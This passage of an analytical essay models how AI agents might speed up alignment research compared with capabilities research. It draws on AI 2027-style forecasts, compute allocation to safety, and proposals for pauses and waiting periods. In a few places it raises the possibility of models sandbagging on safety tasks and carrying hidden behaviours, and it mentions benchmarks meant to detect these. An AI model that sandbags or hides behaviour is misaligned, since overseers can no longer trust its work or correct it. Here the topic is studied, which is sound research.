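| Labor, unscored work 1.2 times as fast | 5.9x | 2.7x |
| Labor, unscored work 3 times as fast | 8.5x | 5.0x |
| Progress, unscored work 1.2 times as fast | 2.4x | 2.2x |
| Progress, unscored work 3 times as fast | 2.9x | 3.6x |

Labor increases much more in capabilities research than in alignment research (5.9 against 2.7 times), but progress speeds up by nearly the same factor (2.4 against 2.2). The difference narrows because the calculation assumes that alignment research depends less on computing power. If it depended on computing as much as capabilities research does, its progress would be 1.6 times the old pace instead of 2.2. If alignment research needs little computing and AI also becomes moderately useful for unscored work, alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research.

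So two people could agree about what agents can do today but disagree about whether alignment or capabilities research will advance faster, because only one of them thinks alignment experiments are cheap. No measurement supports the power of 0.8. The example also assumes that scored work speeds up equally in both fields, which would be wrong if models sandbagged on safety tasks, and it counts false results as progress. If hidden errors spoiled a quarter of the alignment results, the figure of 2.2 would fall to about 1.6.

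### What published forecasts cover

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research and has revised them sharply this year. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

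By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three forecasters assumed that companies would move as fast as technically feasible.

Their favorite method extrapolated coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they tracked the excess over 1 and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier because his forecast combined several methods.

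Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. This surprised them, because even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

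| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

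Several of these methods start from the same METR estimate, which outsiders can't fully check, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's acceleration was partly a late gain from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggests, several of the dates would move later together. Anthropic's automation levels can also exaggerate small gains in reliability.

The group's model depends heavily on AI's research taste, which it rates on a scale of human researchers and which improves as AI progresses. The simple version extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and ignores any further speedup from automation. The full version includes that speedup and usually starts from a higher level of taste. In its median run, AI already matched a median researcher in September 2026. That explains most of the difference between February and the later dates. When Lifland and colleagues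 also required the model to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, its predictions moved later.

Neither these headline dates nor the definition of the milestone separates alignment research from capabilities research. A company might prefer AI researchers to the best human researchers because the AIs were brilliant at capabilities work, even if they were mediocre at alignment. A single scale for taste doesn't separate the two either. In *TasteVal*, the best model chose training experiments more efficiently than experts, but in the *TASTE* benchmark, two leading models were close to chance at matching safety researchers' judgments of proposals. If taste in alignment research improves more slowly, the forecast date applies only to capabilities research.

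The group is much less optimistic about alignment. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. In December, Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that people are probably more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI's help on safety research. Together with the 2027 forecast, this implies that capabilities will arrive well before the means to align them, but the reason is unclear. Agents might be slow to take over alignment research, they might take it over quickly and still need years, or people might be unable to trust what the agents produce.

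Africa comes closer to a separate forecast, because he gives different dates for different kinds of alignment work. But neither he nor Cotton-Barratt estimates how much faster alignment research as a whole will become.

Better data would make such an estimate possible. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies test models separately on safety research and capabilities research, and ask staff on both kinds of team how much AI helps their work. A randomized experiment in which some researchers in each group work without AI would be more reliable but take much more work. With the survey results alone, a forecaster could replace the invented 5.9 and 2.7 with rough measurements.

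### The share of compute given to safety

A laboratory can also change the outcome by moving resources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own classification, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the single week of July 13 to 20, while AI-driven research took about 12%. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that the safety share doesn't directly represent its total effort on safety.

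In the worked example, if labor has a weight of 0.8 in alignment research and computing has the remaining 0.2, doubling safety's share of computing from 6% to 12% would speed up alignment research by only 15%. If capabilities research uses the rest, its share would fall from 94% to 88%, and it would slow by about 3%. A fivefold increase in safety's share, to 30%, would speed up alignment research by 38% and slow capabilities research by 14%.

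These gains are small because a field that needs little computing benefits little from having more. Alignment research did well in the example for the same reason, since a shortage of computing does such a field little harm. Someone who uses this low need to argue that alignment research can withstand a shortage can't also expect much from reallocating processors to it.

The calculation holds labor fixed, but a safety team with twice the computing could also run twice as many agents. If agents did all of the team's work, both inputs would double, and so would the pace. The speedup from doubling computing is probably between 15% and 100%, and it should grow as agents take over more of the unscored work that now depends on people.

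Taking computing away from capabilities research has a larger effect on the balance. Dean and Larsen (2026) illustrate this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* with two imaginary companies. One gives 66% of its computing to capabilities research. The other, which has slowed down on purpose, gives it 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Under the square-root rule, with labor unchanged, capabilities research at the second company would run at 55% of the first company's pace. The slowdown would be greater if the second company also had fewer processors for its research agents.

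Outsiders would need a way to check such a promise. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job they run, with its processor-hours and details of its purpose, then classify each job and publish the totals. They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough, since a company under pressure would have reasons to cheat. But they argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Training models on human feedback began as safety research and made models far more useful, so even an honest company could classify such work either way.

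### Turning unscored problems into scored ones

In the worked example, alignment researchers gain more from finding partial measures for their unscored problems than from speeding up the work that is already scored. If these measures move 15 of the 35 percentage points of unscored work into the partly scored category, the researchers' labor speedup rises from 2.7 to 3.5. Their progress rises from 2.2 to 2.7 times the old pace, ahead of the capabilities team's 2.4. Making their scored work another ten times faster would raise the labor speedup only to 2.8.

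frmsaul argues for doing this on a large scale. Companies already have benchmarks for AI's ability to improve AI, and data companies sell them training tasks of that kind. Safety research has a few narrow benchmarks, such as *AuditBench* for finding hidden behaviors in models, and at least two small companies that specialize in safety tasks. frmsaul proposes one large benchmark that would cover many kinds of safety research, so that laboratories compete to build the best safety assistant. It would also show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which model, and might expose sandbagging, since a model that excels at similar capabilities tasks would have a suspiciously low score.

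Cotton-Barratt agrees that people should work on specifying better measures, because a lot of automated empirical research may arrive before the rest of research is automated. But he warns that people could become better at training aligned models than at measuring alignment. In that case, a team would get safer models by following its best judgment than by optimizing its best score. In the August experiment, methods tuned to one benchmark carried over to almost nothing else, which is some evidence for this worry. If a problem were moved into the scored column too early, the change would look like progress in the calculation above, but automated work on that problem would produce wrong answers faster.

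Another option is to make agents better at the unscored work directly. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting examples of good conceptual research to train on, and building scaffolds that help current models produce more of it. He thinks this is probably worth doing but calls it somewhat fraught, because the same skills could contribute to dangerous technologies.

Africa recommends that funders stop paying for implementation, which agents can increasingly do, and instead support senior researchers who are good at choosing directions. In the worked example, doubling the number of people at a laboratory who can do unscored alignment work would have the same effect as raising the speedup of that work from 1.2 to 2.4, provided they could divide the work without getting in each other's way. Labor productivity would rise to 4.4 times the old level. In practice the gain would be smaller, because such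 researchers are scarce and the work is hard to divide.

### Delays and waiting periods

Companies can also slow capabilities research and let alignment research catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

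In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. Anthropic delayed pretraining a model by six weeks while other research continued. It also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between developing a new model and using it for capabilities research. For the legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any model with significantly greater capabilities.

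Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such measures would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Researchers keep finding improvements during those weeks, so most of the progress isn't lost. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

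Amodei's version of the waiting period has a further advantage, not reflected in these delays, of letting alignment researchers use the new model immediately, since it restricts only work that makes future models more capable. If the new model is the one that makes unscored work 3 times as fast, alignment research would run at 3.6 times its old pace during the wait, and capabilities research at 2.4 times. If a company produced a new model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would give alignment researchers this advantage for just under a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait would give it to them permanently.

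Each extra month also produces more alignment research when agents do some of the work. At 2.2 times the old pace, two extra months yield as much as about four and a half months did before AI, and at 3.6 times the pace, a little over seven. The best time for a long delay would therefore be after agents become useful for alignment but before they become dangerous, though people may not be able to tell when that is. Delaying too early would postpone the models that would have sped up alignment research.

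Whether a few months are enough depends on how much alignment research remains. If the remaining work would take people ten years without AI, it would take about four and a half years at 2.2 times that pace and just under three at 3.6 times. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.
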